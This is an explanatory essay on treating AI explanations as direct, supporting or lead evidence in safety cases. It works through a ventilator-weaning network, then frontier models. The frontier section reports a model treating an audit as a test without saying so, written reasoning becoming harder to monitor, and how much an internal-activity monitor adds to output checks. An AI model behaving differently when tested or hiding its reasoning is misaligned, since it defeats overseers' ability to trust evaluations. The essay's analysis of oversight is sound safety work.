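Even if the ranking is faithful and makes medical sense, the network might not be able to identify when a patient is ready to have the tube removed. Clinicians control the ventilator's mode, and they may reduce its support when they are preparing to remove the tube. If the training labels record when they removed it, the network could score well by detecting that they had already decided to do so. The ranking would still make medical sense, because the settings that reveal the decision are also medically relevant. The team could check for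 this by testing the network only on records from before anyone began to reduce support.

Attributions can also help a team choose between models. The two ventilator networks from 2021 were almost equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.93 to 0.94, but relied differently on age and gender. These results should not be combined with those from 2022, which came from a different set-up where the ordinary neural network reached an AUC of only 0.784.

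McDermid and colleagues tested the 2021 networks on 231 admissions. If each admission counted once, the 0.6 percentage point difference in accuracy amounts to one or two patients, too few to justify choosing one network over the other. The attributions were more informative. They showed that the network that relied less on age and gender also relied more on features a clinician would normally consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. This is a reason to prefer that network, but claiming that it treats men and women equally well would require error rates for each group.

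### Three counterfactuals for one patient

Jia and colleagues also wanted to show that the network was robust and that its predictions did not depend too heavily on any one feature. They chose a 78-year-old woman with a score of 0.93, where a score above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. They used DiCE to generate three counterfactuals that would change the prediction to "ready".

| | Original | First | Second | Third |
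|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Features changed | – | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| PEEP | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Test of breathing unaided | No result | Completed | Completed | Completed |
| Ventilator mode | Original | Changed | Changed | Changed |

They conclude that at least five features must change before the prediction does. But five is only the fewest changed in any of the three counterfactuals that DiCE generated, and fewer might be enough. DiCE also aims for variety, so some of its counterfactuals may make larger changes than necessary.

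All three counterfactuals lower the PEEP, change the ventilator's mode and add a successful breathing test. These three changes might be enough, or even the breathing test alone. The team could find out by running the network on every smaller combination of the five changes in the first counterfactual, since there are only 30.

If the breathing test alone were enough to change the network's prediction, one mistaken entry in the patient's record could make it declare her ready. But a useful model probably should respond strongly when a patient shows that she can breathe unaided. The number of changed features is therefore a poor measure of robustness unless clinicians also decide which changes should matter.

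Jia and colleagues acknowledge that one patient is not enough to show robustness. Even if they had picked her at random and she had passed a proper test, they could be 95 per cent confident only that the network would fail the test for no more than 95 per cent of patients. If 231 randomly chosen patients all passed, that upper limit would fall to about 1.3 per cent.

They also suggest that counterfactuals could help clinicians plan treatment once the network is in use. But a clinician who lowers the PEEP may change the network's prediction without making the patient any readier.

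### Direct evidence, support and leads

Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but can't assure safety by themselves, and that a system like theirs will often need clinical trials as well. A reviewer also has to decide whether each explanation can serve as direct evidence for a claim, as support for other evidence, or only as a lead to investigate.

An explanation is direct evidence for a claim if it establishes the claim on its own. It can do this only if the claim is about the model or system and goes no further than what someone has checked. For example, the first counterfactual is direct evidence that the woman's score falls to 0.44 with those five changes, because the team ran the network with them. The design of the retinal system is direct evidence that its second network makes the diagnosis from the map. If a lender uses a weighted sum, the weights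 are direct evidence of how much each feature counts.

An assurance case needs premises about medicine or lending, as well as these facts, to establish that a patient is ready, a diagnosis is right or a loan decision is fair.

An explanation supports other evidence if it removes a reason to doubt that evidence. The ventilator network's AUC is the main evidence that it can distinguish patients who are ready from those who are not. A reviewer might worry that the network achieved this AUC by using irrelevant information. The DeepLIFT ranking makes that less likely but does not rule it out, for the reasons already given.

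To tell whether an explanation is only supporting evidence, a reviewer can remove it from the argument and check what evidence remains for the claim. In the ventilator argument, removing the ranking would leave the claim of a valid clinical association with no evidence about this particular network, so the argument is using the ranking as direct evidence when it can only be supporting evidence. Testing the network on records from before staff reduced the ventilator's support would provide stronger evidence for the claim.

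An explanation is only a lead until someone tests what it suggests. The influence analysis is such a lead, suggesting that training on failed extubations may make the network predict too early that patients are ready. The assurance case should cite the test that follows, such as a count of each network's premature predictions. In the COVID-19 study, the highlighted letters at the edge of the X-rays were a lead, and the evidence came from swapping them between images.

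An explanation that is only a lead can still justify delaying approval, because ignoring a real fault could kill people, while checking a false alarm takes only some time. If an explanation suggests that a network relies on hospital tags, the team should record this doubt next to the claim it affects and investigate before relying on that claim. An explanation that doesn't highlight the tags is not enough to remove the doubt.

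Retraining a model can also turn an explanation from direct evidence into a lead for further testing. Jia and colleagues say that developers should regenerate explanations whenever they update a model. A counterfactual from last year's version shows what to test in the new one, but it is not evidence of how the new one behaves.

### Safety cases for frontier models

These distinctions matter more for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that a safety case covers a given application in a given operating environment. A ventilator model has one task, and its developers can list the 25 features it uses. The developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee every application, so evidence about single decisions covers a much smaller part of what the model might do.

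Explanations are still rare in safety cases for AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and classified the evidence each used. About 40 explicitly used tests of behaviour, while only six used evidence about how a model works, such as attributions. At most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after deployment.

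Research on AI systems in use has a similar gap. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of how organisations put principles such as fairness and explainability into practice. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer evaluated them in realistic production settings.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests that studying a model's internal mechanisms could help people build safety cases if the results were thorough enough. Since then, teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes the DeepMind team's change from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems and measuring whether its methods help. *Interpretability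 team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic towards safety work that can have an effect within about 18 months.

For now, a safety case can't rely on a complete explanation to support a broad claim, such as that a model has no harmful aims. It can use narrower findings, which are increasingly needed because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A developer whose safety case depends on reading a model's reasoning therefore has to measure, for each new model, how much that reasoning reveals.

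One alternative is to translate a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first describes a pattern of activity in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the pattern from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true or readable descriptions. A description could therefore let the second copy reconstruct the pattern and still mislead a person.

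Anthropic used these descriptions in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model. Some indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test, although it had not written this in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods, such as varying the prompt.

In a safety case, such a finding mainly weakens the evidence from the model's good behaviour in tests. The description is only a lead to investigate until other methods confirm it. Once they do, the developer has to add caveats to the test results or design better tests.

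Some of the monitors that Anthropic runs on its released models also use tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. But Lindsey cautions that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. A safety case can include such a monitor as an extra safeguard if the developer measures how much protection it adds.

Suppose checking a model's outputs catches 90 of every 100 harmful actions, and a monitor of its internal activity catches 60. If the two fail independently, 4 harmful actions in 100 get past both. If the monitor catches only actions that the output check also catches, 10 get past and the monitor adds nothing. The developer therefore has to test the monitor on harmful actions the output check misses. The monitor's descriptions can't replace that test, however clear and convincing they are.

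The people who approve a system also have to understand the case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that time pressure and AI-generated documents can produce safety cases that look coherent but nobody really understands. They want developers to identify each simplification in a case and show that it is true enough for the decision.

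This test is useful for explanations because they nearly always simplify. The imaginary patient with the lowest value of every feature may be good enough for deciding which features to discuss with clinicians, but not for telling a regulator that gender has no effect on the predictions.

Barrett and colleagues also want decision-makers to show that they understand the case by explaining it, reasoning from it, making predictions, challenging it and revising it. For the ventilator model, an examiner could show a hospital manager several explained predictions and ask what the network would predict for a new patient. A manager who can't answer should not rely on those explanations to approve the system.

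They tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for its robots, and on an argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They could apply it to both, and looking for weak points in their own understanding led them to change the safety argument and the system. But they designed the tests for decision-makers without giving them to anyone, so it remains unclear how well such tests would expose a lack of understanding.

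The robotics company would also have benefited from a safety case for the AI model inside the agent, which it could have included in its own safety case. Barrett and colleagues report that frontier developers do not currently provide safety cases for their models. A company that builds a product on a frontier model therefore has to argue that the whole product is safe without the developer's argument about the model.
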